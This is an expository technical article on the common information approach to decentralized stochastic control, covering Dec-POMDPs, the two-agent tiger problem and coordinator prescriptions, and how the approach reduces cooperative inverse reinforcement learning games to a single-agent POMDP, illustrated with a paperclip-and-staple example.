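# The common information approach to decentralized control and its use in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

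## Background: one decision-maker, and several who know different things

The common information approach is a control theory method for planning for several decision-makers who share one goal but know different things. It recasts their problem as a problem for a single decision-maker, for which solution methods have existed for decades. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis gave the method its general form in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012; journal version 2013), with sensor networks, communication networks and smart grids in mind. AI safety researchers later applied it to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a robot serves a human whose reward function it does not know. Both groups needed such a method because the standard theory for one decision-maker fails for two who know different things, as this section explains.

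### One decision-maker

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that acts step by step in a world it can see completely. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that this action leads to state $s'$. The next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, however the world got there. Dynamic programming finds the best policy by working backward from the end. With one step left, the agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. With $k$ steps left, the best achievable total is

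$$V_k(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V_{k-1}(s') \Big].$$

Each step of the calculation picks one action for each state, which is why MDPs are comparatively easy.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) the agent no longer sees the state. After each action it receives an observation $o$, which has probability $O(s',a,o)$ if action $a$ led to state $s'$. The agent could remember every action and observation so far, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially with time. Instead it can keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states, and revise it by Bayes' rule:

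$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state before the observation is used, the factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) works through an example with two states. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door, and −1 for listening. Listening correctly identifies the tiger's door with probability 0.85. Whenever the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

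Let $b$ be the probability that the tiger is on the left, at first 0.5. One growl from the left raises it to 0.85, and a second raises it to $0.85^2/(0.85^2+0.15^2)$, or about 0.97. If the agent has a single action left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of $10b - 100(1-b)$. This exceeds the reward of $-1$ for listening only if $b$ is above 0.90. The expected reward for opening the door is $-6.5$ after one growl and about 6.7 after two, so the agent should open it only after the second.

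A growl from each side brings the belief back to 0.5, so an agent that has heard left, right, left has the same belief as one that has heard left once. If the problem goes on indefinitely, the best policy is to listen until the growls on one side outnumber those on the other by two. If hearing is only 65% accurate, the margin rises to five.

The belief can replace the whole history because it meets three conditions, which *Decentralized stochastic control* (Mahajan and Mannan, 2013) gives in general form: the agent can compute the belief from what it knows, the probabilities of the next belief depend only on the present belief and action, and so does the expected reward. The belief is therefore the state of an MDP, and dynamic programming applies again. Perfect memory matters because each update starts from the previous belief and the last action. Once the agent knows which actions it took,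 its belief does not depend on the rule it used to choose them, which turns out to be decisive for teams.

### Two agents at the same doors

*Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, 2011) describes a two-agent version of the tiger problem, a common test case for planning algorithms. At every step, each agent listens or opens a door. The agents cannot talk, and neither observes what the other does or hears. When both listen, each hears the tiger behind the correct door with probability 0.85, independently of the other, so both hear correctly with probability 0.72.

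The agents share one reward. As long as nobody opens the tiger's door, the reward is $-2$ times the fraction of agents listening plus 20 times the fraction opening the good door (*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs*, 2024). That makes $-2$ if both listen, 9 if one opens the good door while the other listens, and 20 if both open it. Opening the tiger's door brings a penalty, which is smaller if both open it together. The agents do not notice the tiger's attack, and the game continues.

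Suppose agent 1 listens twice and hears the tiger on the left both times. A lone agent would hold a belief of 0.97. But if agent 2 opened a door at the second step, the tiger moved and the second growl was pure noise, so the correct belief is 0.5. *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014) points out that the listening agent cannot tell that this happened. Agent 1 therefore has to predict agent 2's actions to work out where the tiger is, so its belief depends on the rule agent 2 uses to choose them. A lone agent knows its own past actions, so it can compute its belief without considering the rule that chose them.

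Better hearing would only partly help. In a variant in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014), each agent also hears creaks that indicate, with 90% accuracy, whether the other has just opened a door. Each agent must still guess what the other is about to do, because if the other opens a door, everything the agent has learned about the tiger becomes worthless. If each agent models the other, including the other's model of it, the chain of models never ends.

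Even if the agents know each other's policies, their beliefs can disagree. After one round of listening, they have heard growls from opposite sides with probability $2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15$, about a quarter. After two rounds, about 3 times in 100, one agent has heard left twice and the other right twice. If each applies the lone agent's update, each is 97% confident that the tiger is behind a different door, and if both act on that confidence, one of them opens the door to the tiger. An agent that had heard all four growls would hold a belief of 0.5 and keep listening, but neither agent can compute this joint belief without the other's observations. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2014), in *The Common-Information Approach to Decentralized Stochastic Control*, give the same two obstacles, inconsistent beliefs and the need to predict the others' actions, as the reason a controller's own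 belief about the state is not enough in a team.

### The joint problem and its difficulty

The general model of such a team is the decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of states, a starting distribution over them, and a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent. The transitions, the observations and the single shared reward depend on the actions of all the agents. An agent's policy maps the sequence of observations that agent has received to an action. The task is to find a joint policy, consisting of one policy per agent, that maximizes the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

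Planning happens in advance and in one place, with the full model available, and only the execution is decentralized. Oliehoek and colleagues also prove that some deterministic joint policy is always optimal, so in principle a computer could find an optimal policy by trying all the deterministic ones. In the two-agent tiger problem, with three actions and two observations per agent, there are 729 deterministic joint policies for a horizon of two steps, about 4.8 million for three and about $2 \times 10^{14}$ for four. The count is doubly exponential because the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of histories.

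A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to avoid this growth in the worst case. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) studied the problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy that earns at least some target reward over a horizon shorter than the number of states. They showed that this problem is NEXP-complete with two or more agents. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, where the solution may itself be exponentially long. "Complete" means that the problem belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

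Their proof uses a tiling puzzle. The puzzle is to decide whether square tiles of given types can cover a huge grid, subject to rules about which types may sit side by side or one above the other. The grid's width is written in binary, so a short description can specify an exponentially large grid. Bernstein and colleagues turn each such puzzle into a game for two agents. The game picks two squares at random and reveals the position of one to each agent, one bit at a time. Each agent then names a tile for its own square. The pair loses a point if the squares coincide and the tiles differ, if the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash, or if a tile breaks the rule for the corner square. Since neither agent knows which square the other has seen, they can be sure of not losing a point only if both policies encode the same complete, valid tiling. A joint policy that never loses a point therefore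 exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The difficulty comes entirely from what each agent does not know about the other's information; if one agent saw both squares, it could pick two compatible tiles without needing a full tiling.

No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP of this kind in polynomial time, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst case most likely takes doubly exponential time. The corresponding question is P-complete for MDPs, and so solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs, whose exact algorithms take exponential time at worst. They concluded that a Dec-POMDP is not a POMDP "in disguise" that established techniques could solve after an easy conversion. The result does not rule out a conversion into an enormous POMDP, and it may not apply to special teams whose members' information differs in some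 simple way.

### Two methods from before 2013

Control theorists already had two general ways to approach such problems. One, the person-by-person approach, improves one agent's strategy at a time. It starts from a guess at everyone's strategy, holds all but one fixed, and replaces the remaining one with a best response. The agents with fixed strategies become part of the environment, so the remaining agent faces an ordinary POMDP whose hidden state consists of the state of the world and whatever the others have observed. The procedure then moves to the next agent, and it stops when no agent can do better by changing its strategy alone.

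The procedure may stop at a poor joint strategy. Oliehoek and colleagues describe a game in which two agents want to meet at place A or place B and do not care which. In a modified version, meeting at A is worth 10, meeting at B is worth 1, and not meeting is worth 0. If both agents initially plan to go to B, neither gains by switching alone, so the procedure stops with a value of 1. This would happen however much meeting at A were worth. Mahajan and Mannan compare such a result to a Nash equilibrium and note that it can be arbitrarily worse than the best joint strategy.

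The approach is more dependable for finding out what an agent can safely ignore. Mahajan and Mannan give the example of two devices that send data packets over one channel. Each device can store a single packet, and simultaneous transmissions fail. Both devices see which transmissions took place. If packets arrive at the two devices independently, each device can forget what its store held in the past and keep only the present contents and the history that both have seen. This holds whatever strategy the other device follows, so it also holds for the best pair of strategies.

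The designer's approach finds the best joint strategy directly, from the viewpoint of a designer who knows the model and all the probabilities but observes nothing while the system runs. For every time step, the designer chooses a control law for each agent, which is a function that maps whatever the agent might know at that time to an action. Dynamic programming works for this problem because there is again only one decision-maker, and the resulting strategy is optimal for the whole team.

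The drawback is that each step requires a large search. At the third step of the two-agent tiger problem, each agent has heard two sounds, so it has four possible histories and $3^4 = 81$ possible control laws. The designer must compare 6,561 pairs of laws, whereas a lone agent with a given belief compares three actions. By the fifth step, each agent has about 43 million possible laws. Researchers often combined the two methods, first finding what each agent could ignore and then letting the designer search over the remaining laws. Even then, the designer must decide in advance how each agent responds to every piece of information, including information that all the agents will share. The common information approach reduces this work by giving the planning to an imaginary coordinator who sees the shared information.

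A human and a robot are a team of this kind when only the human knows what she wants. They share one reward, because the robot's task is to bring about what she wants. If she is packing for a trip and lays a coat on the bed, the robot can treat the coat as a sign of a cold destination only if it has some idea of what she would have laid out for a warm one, which means predicting her policy. She may lay out the coat first because she expects the robot to infer that the destination is cold and fetch her gloves. A robot that takes her behaviour as fixed and plans its best response has carried out one round of the person-by-person method, and it can miss a better arrangement in which she chooses her actions partly to inform the robot.

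## The common information approach

### One decision with a shared signal

Nayyar and colleagues introduce the method with a team that acts only once. Two controllers each choose one of two actions, and their joint reward depends on both actions and a hidden state. Before choosing, both controllers see a common binary signal, and each also sees a private one. A controller's rule assigns an action to each of the four combinations of signals, so each controller has $2^4 = 16$ possible rules. A brute-force search computes the expected reward of all $16 \times 16 = 256$ pairs of rules.

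The common information approach adds an imaginary coordinator who sees the shared signal but neither private signal. The coordinator gives each controller a prescription, which lists an action for each value of that controller's private signal. Each controller has $2^2 = 4$ possible prescriptions, which makes 16 pairs. The coordinator compares these pairs once for each of the shared signal's two values, so the search covers only $16 + 16 = 32$ pairs.

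To see why this shorter search misses nothing, let $y$ be the shared signal, $\ell^1$ and $\ell^2$ the private signals, and $\gamma^i_y$ the prescription for controller $i$ when the shared signal is $y$. The expected reward is

$$\Pr(y{=}0)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\gamma^1_0(\ell^1),\gamma^2_0(\ell^2)) \mid y{=}0\big] + \Pr(y{=}1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,\gamma^1_1(\ell^1),\gamma^2_1(\ell^2)) \mid y{=}1\big].$$

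The prescriptions for $y=0$ appear only in the first term and those for $y=1$ only in the second, so the coordinator can maximize each term separately. If the shared signal had five possible values, a brute-force search would compare $16^5$, or about a million, pairs of rules, while the coordinator would compare 80 pairs of prescriptions. The coordinator can't split the problem by private signal in the same way. The best prescription for controller 1 depends on what controller 2 will do, so the coordinator still has to compare prescriptions in pairs.

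### The general model

Most teams act repeatedly and gain information as they do. In the general model, which Nayyar and colleagues call partial history sharing, controller $i$ has three sources of information at step $t$: a new observation of the state, a local memory that holds some of its own earlier observations and actions, and a shared memory that every controller can read and from which nothing is deleted. After acting, each controller sends part of its data to the shared memory and keeps some or all of the rest, under a protocol the designers fix in advance.

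Let $c_t$ be the common information, which is the content of the shared memory, and let $\ell^i_t$ be controller $i$'s private information, which is its new observation and local memory. Let $z_t$ be the data the controllers add to the shared memory after step $t$. Each controller chooses its action by a rule $a^i_t = g^i_t(\ell^i_t, c_t)$, and the task is to find the rules that maximize the expected total of $R(s_t, a_t)$ over $T$ steps.

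Control theorists had studied many special cases separately. In some, the controllers share everything after a delay of a few steps, or at regular intervals. In others, they share only their actions, or nothing. Nayyar and colleagues also allow observations that all the controllers receive at the same time, which requires only small changes to the argument.

### The argument in five stages

The argument starts by defining a coordinator that, at each step, knows $c_t$ and its own earlier prescriptions, and chooses a new prescription $\gamma^i_t$ for every controller. The controllers become passive, and controller $i$ only applies its prescription to its private information to get its action, $a^i_t = \gamma^i_t(\ell^i_t)$. Mahajan and Mannan explain that a single plan that all the controllers can follow must depend only on what they all know. If such a plan specified actions directly, the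 controllers would never use their private information and the team would generally do worse, so the coordinator has to choose functions instead.

The coordinator's problem is a POMDP. Its hidden state is $x_t = (s_t, \ell^1_t, \dots, \ell^n_t)$, the state of the system together with the controllers' private information. Its actions are the prescriptions, and its observations are the data $z_t$ that arrive in the shared memory. The hidden state must include the private information because the prescriptions map that information to the controllers' actions. Together, $x_t$ and the prescriptions determine the actions, the reward and the data the controllers will share. The probabilities of the next state therefore depend only on $x_t$ and the prescriptions, as the definition of a POMDP requires.

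The third stage applies the standard theory. The coordinator keeps a belief $b_t$ over $x_t$. Let $h(x,\gamma)$ be the data that the controllers would share if the hidden state were $x$ and the prescriptions $\gamma$. After seeing $z_t$, the coordinator discards every $x$ that would have produced different data, rescales the remaining probabilities, and moves one step forward:

$$b_{t+1}(x') = \frac{\sum_{x:\,h(x,\gamma_t)=z_t} \Pr(x' \mid x,\gamma_t)\, b_t(x)}{\sum_{x:\,h(x,\gamma_t)=z_t} b_t(x)}.$$

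Dynamic programming then works backward from $V_{T+1} = 0$:

$$V_t(b) = \max_{\gamma^1,\dots,\gamma^n} \mathbb{E}\Big[R\big(s_t,\gamma^1(\ell^1_t),\dots,\gamma^n(\ell^n_t)\big) + V_{t+1}(b_{t+1}) \;\Big|\; b_t = b\Big].$$

This has the same form as the calculation for a lone agent, except that the maximum runs over tuples of functions.

The fourth stage, Proposition 3 in the paper, shows that the coordinator can achieve exactly what the original team can. Given any team rules $g^i_t$, the coordinator can substitute the common information $c_t$ into each rule and give each controller the resulting function of private information alone. Mahajan and Mannan illustrate this substitution with $f(x,y) = x^2 + xy + y^2$, where setting $x=2$ leaves the function $y^2 + 2y + 4$. Conversely, the controllers can implement any coordinator strategy. The strategy may depend on earlier prescriptions, which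 are not in the shared memory, but the controllers can reconstruct them. Since $c_t$ contains all earlier common information, they can compute the first prescriptions from $c_1$, the second from $c_2$ and the first, and so on.

To prove that the expected rewards match, Nayyar and colleagues fix the starting state and every random disturbance in advance. The first observations are then identical in the two systems, so the controllers take the same first actions, which lead to the same next state and memories. The same reasoning applies at each later step. Since the two systems earn the same reward for every starting state and set of disturbances, they earn the same on average.

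The last stage carries the solution back to the team. By Theorem 2, there are optimal rules of the form

$$a^i_t = g^i_t(\ell^i_t, b_t),$$

so each controller can replace the whole shared history with the belief $b_t$. By Theorem 3, the dynamic program above finds such rules: for each belief $b$, the maximizing $\gamma^i$ tells controller $i$ what to do with each value of its private information.

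### Two devices on one channel

The two devices from the previous section, which share one channel and can each store one packet, show how the belief works. A device's private information is whether it holds a packet, and the common information is the record of past transmissions. A device with an empty store cannot send, so each device has only two possible prescriptions, "send if you have a packet" and "stay silent". The reward is 1 for each successful transmission, and a new packet arrives at each device with probability 0.3 per step.

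If the devices hold packets with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, allowing only device 1 to send earns $p_1$ on average at this step. Allowing both earns $p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1)$, because simultaneous transmissions fail. Allowing both is better when both probabilities are 0.3 (0.42 against 0.3) but worse when both are 0.6 (0.48 against 0.6).

Suppose both probabilities are 0.3, the coordinator allows only device 1 to send, and the channel stays silent. Device 1 must have been empty, so the probability that it holds a packet at the next step is 0.3, the chance of a new arrival. Device 2 was not allowed to send, so its silence reveals nothing about whether it had a packet, and the probability that it holds one at the next step rises to $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.51$. The belief update includes the prescriptions because what an action reveals about private information depends on the prescription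 that produced it.

Mahajan and Mannan solve a version in which other traffic sometimes occupies the channel and each attempt has a cost. With a cost of 0.2, the optimal strategy nearly always gives the turn to the device likelier to hold a packet. The exception is right after an attempt meets a busy channel, when the other device gets the turn. With a cost of 0.1, the optimal strategy also has both devices try at some beliefs.

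### Why the team needs no actual coordinator

The coordinator uses only what every controller knows. Each controller can therefore run the coordinator's calculation, find the same prescriptions as the others, and apply its own prescription to its private information. The controllers only need to agree beforehand on the strategy, including how to break ties. In their 2014 chapter, Nayyar and colleagues describe the coordinator as an invention "purely for conceptual clarity".

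This also removes the two obstacles in the tiger problem. Agents with different private beliefs still share the belief $b_t$, because they compute it from the same data. An agent still cannot predict another's action, but it knows exactly how that action depends on the other's private information. However, if an agent departs from its prescription, the others will misinterpret its actions, and the shared belief will be wrong.

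### Origins and advantages

The method grew out of a problem that the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen posed in 1971, in which controllers learn each other's observations and actions only after a fixed delay. He conjectured a form for the best strategies, which Varaiya and Walrand later showed was correct for a delay of one step but not for longer delays. In 2011, Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis used a coordinator to find a correct form, in which each controller needs only the data it has not yet shared and a belief about the current state and everyone's unshared data. They had presented an early version of the general method at a conference in 2008. The 2013 paper shows that its model and the 2008 model can each represent the other, and it uses a simpler belief.

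The person-by-person approach cannot prove Theorem 2. If controller 2 follows an arbitrary strategy that uses the entire shared history, controller 1 may need the entire history to predict controller 2's actions, so it cannot safely reduce that history to a belief. The reduction is safe only if all the controllers make it together, which the coordinator can arrange.

The common information approach requires a smaller search than the designer's approach, because the coordinator chooses only the part of each rule that applies to the common information it has seen. In their 2014 chapter, Nayyar and colleagues compare the two searches for a two-controller team that acts twice and has only binary variables. The team has $2^{40}$, or about a trillion, pairs of strategies. At the second step, the coordinator must evaluate every combination of 4 shared histories, 16 pairs of earlier prescriptions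 and 256 pairs of new ones, which makes 16,384 evaluations. The first step adds 32.

The person-by-person approach is still useful as a first step. In the channel example, a device's private information is a single bit only because that approach has already shown that the device can ignore its past contents.

### Where the construction breaks

The coordinator must remember everything it has seen, as the single agent in a POMDP does. If the shared memory loses some of its contents, the belief update fails and Theorems 2 and 3 no longer hold.

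In the model, a controller's own data alone determines what it keeps in its local memory. If it could copy items there from the shared memory, $x_t$ would no longer contain enough information to predict $x_{t+1}$. The coordinator would have to include the whole shared memory in the hidden state, which would then grow at every step.

Private information can grow without limit, for example when controllers share their actions but keep all their past observations private. The theorems still hold over a finite horizon, but the number of prescriptions soon becomes unmanageable. Over an infinite horizon with discounted rewards, Nayyar and colleagues prove that one unchanging rule is optimal, but only if the set of possible private information stays the same over time. This condition can depend on details of the model. Mahajan and Mannan point out that if packets do not arrive independently at the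 two devices, the argument for forgetting old contents fails, and the method no longer yields an infinite-horizon dynamic program.

Finally, the controllers may have no common information, as in the original two-agent tiger problem. The theorems still hold but are uninformative. The coordinator observes nothing, so it is the same as the designer, and its belief depends only on the prescriptions it has already chosen. Theorem 2 reduces to the fact that each controller acts on its private information. If the controllers instead have no private information, the prescriptions are actions and the problem is an ordinary POMDP.

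### The number of prescriptions

The centralized problem can still be large. If an agent's private information can take $m$ values and the agent has $k$ actions, there are $k^m$ prescriptions for that agent, and the coordinator must choose one for every agent at once. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives examples of the number of options at a single step. Two agents with four private observations and three actions have $3^4 = 81$ prescriptions each, or 6,561 pairs. Three agents with eight private observations and four actions have 65,536 each, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ combinations.

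The complexity result of Bernstein and colleagues implies that no reformulation can avoid this growth in general. Garrido-Merchán notes that a polynomial-time conversion into a POMDP of polynomial size could exist only if PSPACE equaled NEXP.

Algorithms can still exploit the fact that the actions are functions. *A Novel Point-based Algorithm for Multi-agent Control Using the Common Information Approach* (Tang, Nayyar and Jain, 2023) adapts a standard type of POMDP solver. Such solvers store a collection of plans. Each plan's expected reward is a linear function of the belief, so the solver can quickly find the best stored plan for any belief. To improve the collection, the solver looks for the best action to take before continuing with one of the stored plans. When the actions are prescriptions, this would require trying every prescription.

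Tang and colleagues divide each step in two, so that the coordinator chooses a prescription first for one agent and then for the other. For each stored plan, their algorithm can then build the best prescription by finding the best action for each private value separately. With $k$ actions and $m$ private values, this takes about $k \times m$ comparisons instead of $k^m$. The resulting strategy gives a lower bound on the best achievable reward. The algorithm also computes an upper bound, to show how far the strategy could be from optimal. This still takes a lot of computation, because each update requires solving a type of optimization problem that is NP-hard in general.

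They tested the algorithm on a tiger problem in which the agents learn each other's actions and observations one step late. With two doors, an agent's private information has seven possible values: its latest action and the sound that followed, or nothing at the start. There are therefore $3^{14}$, or about 4.8 million, pairs of prescriptions. With a discount factor of 0.9, the algorithm brought the bounds to within 0.01 of each other in 56 seconds. With three doors there are $4^{26}$, or about $4.5 \times 10^{15}$, pairs, and the same precision took almost 18 hours. With a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the distant future more weight, the bounds for three doors were still 76 and 222 after a day. A standard solver needed over an hour just to start on a much smaller channel problem with 4,096 pairs.

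Other researchers have used neural networks to choose prescriptions without searching through them all. Foerster and colleagues did this in 2019 with the Bayesian action decoder, which they tested on the cooperative card game Hanabi. ReBeL, a 2020 program by Brown and colleagues, extends the idea to poker, where the players are opponents and each effectively has its own coordinator. Garrido-Merchán treats both as approximate versions of the same construction. He concludes that the exact methods are practical only when the agents have little private information, which usually means someone has designed the problem so that most observations are public.

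## How a CIRL game becomes a single-agent problem

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning suits the common information approach unusually well because one of the two players has no private information and the other has a single piece that never changes. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and used the coordinator to simplify it.

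"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" proposes CIRL games as an alternative to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In IRL, a program watches someone act, assumes that she acts optimally, and infers her reward function. The paper identifies two problems with building helpful robots this way. First, a robot that adopted the reward function it inferred from watching someone get her morning coffee would try to get coffee for itself instead of for her. Second, IRL assumes that the person behaves as if nobody were watching, but someone who wants help has reason to explain, demonstrate and answer questions, even if making that one cup takes longer. In a CIRL game, the robot's reward is the human's reward from the start, so both players gain if she teaches and it learns.

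### The game

A CIRL game has a set $S$ of world states, a set of actions for the human and another for the robot, and transition probabilities $T(s,a^H,a^R,s')$. It also has a set $\Theta$ of possible reward parameters. If the parameter is $\theta$, both players receive $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$. A starting distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ and a discount factor $\lambda$ complete the definition.

The game starts with a state and a parameter $\theta$ drawn from $P_0$. Only the human sees $\theta$. At each step, both players see the current state, act at the same time, and then see each other's actions. The robot's policy may depend on past states and actions but not on past rewards, which could reveal $\theta$. The human's policy may depend on the same history and on $\theta$. An optimal policy pair maximizes the expected discounted sum of rewards.

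Both players know $P_0$. In the paper's published NIPS 2016 reviews, one reviewer found this strange, since the human already knows what she wants, and suggested reading $P_0$ as the robot's prior belief. The human still has to know that prior, because she cannot work out what the robot believes without it.

### What the coordinator sees and chooses

The common information consists of all the states so far and both players' past actions, and the only private information is $\theta$. The coordinator therefore gives the human a prescription $\gamma^H$ that assigns an action to every possible $\theta$. The robot has no private information, so the coordinator just gives it an action. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan et al., 2018) gives a kitchen example in which the human prepares bread if she wants a sandwich and tomatoes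 if she wants soup, while the robot prepares bread in either case.

The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, and the coordinator can see the first half of it. Its belief therefore only has to cover $\theta$. After the human takes action $a^H$, the new belief is

$$b'(\theta) = \frac{b(\theta)\,\mathbf{1}[\gamma^H(\theta)=a^H]}{\sum_{\theta'} b(\theta')\,\mathbf{1}[\gamma^H(\theta')=a^H]},$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. As in the general update, values of $\theta$ that do not fit the observed action drop out. The new world state carries no further evidence, because the transitions do not depend on $\theta$. If the prescription assigns the same action to every $\theta$, the belief stays as it was. If it assigns a different action to each, a single action reveals $\theta$.

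The robot has seen everything the coordinator has, so this is also the robot's belief. The best achievable value satisfies

$$V(s,b) = \max_{\gamma^H,\,a^R} \sum_\theta b(\theta)\Big[R(s,\gamma^H(\theta),a^R;\theta) + \lambda \sum_{s'} T(s,\gamma^H(\theta),a^R,s')\,V(s',b')\Big],$$

where $b'$ is the updated belief after the action $\gamma^H(\theta)$. The human's choice affects both the immediate reward and what the robot will believe next, so the calculation weighs the cost of teaching against its benefit.

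Nayyar and colleagues had already covered games of this form in 2013, as a special case they call coupled subsystems with control sharing. In that model, each controller sees a global state, everyone's past actions, and its own local state. In a CIRL game, the global state is $s$, the human's local state is $\theta$, and the robot's local state has only one possible value. Controllers in the model can discard their past local states without loss of optimality. This is trivially true for the human, because $\theta$ never changes. Since each controller needs to keep only its current local state private, the set of possible private information stays the same over time, which is the condition for the infinite-horizon result in the previous section.

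### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the game with a human and a robot who make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The human goes first and makes two items: two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. In their version, $\theta$ can be any number from 0 to 1. If $\theta$ can only be 0.1, 0.48 or 0.9, with equal probability, the human has $3^3 = 27$ prescriptions, which is few enough to compare them all.

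Suppose first that the human acts as an expert in isolation and maximizes the value of her own two items. She makes staples when $\theta$ is 0.1 or 0.48, though at 0.48 they are only slightly better, and she makes paperclips when $\theta$ is 0.9. After seeing two staples, the robot gives 0.1 and 0.48 equal probability. Rewards are linear in $\theta$, so the robot can act as if $\theta$ were the mean, 0.29. At that value, 90 staples are worth 63.9 and 50 of each item are worth 50, so the robot makes staples. This is the best choice if $\theta$ is 0.1, but making 50 of each would be better if $\theta$ is 0.48.

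At 0.48, she can prevent the mistake by making one of each. Her own items are then worth 1.00 instead of 1.04, but the robot's are worth 50 instead of 46.8.

| $\theta$ | Expert in isolation | Total reward | Best prescription | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 staples, then 90 staples | 82.80 | 2 staples, then 90 staples | 82.80 |
| 0.48 | 2 staples, then 90 staples | 47.84 | 1 of each, then 50 of each | 51.00 |
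| 0.9 | 2 paperclips, then 90 paperclips | 82.80 | 2 paperclips, then 90 paperclips | 82.80 |
| Average | | 71.15 | | 72.20 |

None of the other 26 prescriptions reaches 72.2, but the person-by-person approach could miss the one that does. If the human acts as an expert in isolation, the robot never sees her make one of each, so its best response can include any reaction to that. If it would react by making 90 staples, she gains nothing by making one of each at 0.48. Neither player can then improve the result alone, and the procedure stops at 71.15. The coordinator avoids this because it chooses her prescription and the robot's reactions together.

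In the original version, with $\theta$ spread evenly between 0 and 1, an expert in isolation makes one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. A human who foresees the robot's reaction in effect chooses between 92 staples, 51 of each and 92 paperclips, worth $92(1-\theta)$, 51 and $92\theta$ respectively. Making one of each is best for her when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.446 to 0.554. A robot that knew $\theta$ would make 50 of each when $\theta$ is between 4/9 and 5/9, or about 0.444 to 0.556, so she makes one of each in nearly all the cases where the robot should make 50 of each.

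### The theorem and its missing half

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that for every CIRL game there is a POMDP with $|S|\cdot|\Theta|$ hidden states such that, for any policy pair in the game, some POMDP policy has the same expected reward (Theorem 1). In at least one optimal pair, both players use only the current state and the robot's belief, except that the human also uses $\theta$ (Corollary 1). The human can compute the robot's belief because it depends only on common information.

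The hidden state in a CIRL game contains no private histories, so it stays the same size however long the game lasts. This reduces the computation needed, but the number of prescriptions still grows exponentially with the size of $\Theta$.

As printed, the theorem shows only that the POMDP can match any policy pair. This does not guarantee that the POMDP's solution solves the game. A planner that sees $\theta$ and chooses both players' actions can also match every policy pair, with the same number of states. But in the three-value paperclip game, it would have the human make two staples when $\theta = 0.48$ and the robot make 50 paperclips and 50 staples, for an average of 72.21. No policy pair can achieve this, because the robot could not tell 0.48 from 0.1. The equivalence therefore also requires that the two players can carry out any policy of the coordinator, which Proposition 3 of the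 2013 paper proves.

One of the NIPS reviewers called the 2016 proof "either wrong or not clear enough", objecting that the robot cannot simulate a coordinator whose actions include a prescription for someone else. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues both directions of the equivalence and shows that this is not an obstacle, because each player can run the coordinator's whole calculation and use only its own part of the result.

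### Agreement before the human sees θ

The optimal pair is the best the players can do if they agree on a joint plan before the human learns $\theta$. They have to agree beforehand because a prescription also covers the values of $\theta$ that turn out to be false. The robot learns from seeing her make two staples only because it knows what she would have made for other values of $\theta$. If she chose her own code after seeing $\theta$, the robot could not know which code she was using.

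In the three-value game, six prescriptions give each $\theta$ its own action, and under any of them the robot learns $\theta$ exactly. One of the six swaps two signals, so the human chooses one paperclip and one staple when $\theta = 0.1$ and two staples when $\theta = 0.48$. If both players use this prescription, they average 71.95, which is still better than expert behaviour in isolation. If the human uses it while the robot expects the best prescription, the average falls to 60.55.

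Even if both players can do the calculation, they may not choose the same code, because often several of these codes are equally good. Hadfield-Menell's thesis describes a game in which the human first demonstrates a route in a place where lava plays no part, and the robot later has to choose whether to enter a region with lava. Two possible values of $\theta$ differ only in whether lava is good or bad, and under each value several routes are equally good. If the human picks among them at random, the robot learns nothing about lava, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If they agree that one route means "good" and another means "bad", the robot always chooses correctly, without losing her any reward. The opposite code works just as well, so there are several optimal pairs, and a robot that expects the opposite code from the one she uses will make the wrong choice every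 time.

Nayyar and colleagues had in mind engineers who could program every controller in their network, but in a CIRL game one of the players is a human, whom nobody can program. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that making both players follow a set plan "may not be feasible in reality", though they suggest that the optimal pair of policies could help people learn to be better teachers. They left choosing among several optimal pairs to later work. The thesis examines this problem in a setting where the human is still finding out which of several options she prefers and the robot acts for her. If she treats her actions purely as a code, she and the robot can learn as fast as possible, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the robot decodes her actions differently.

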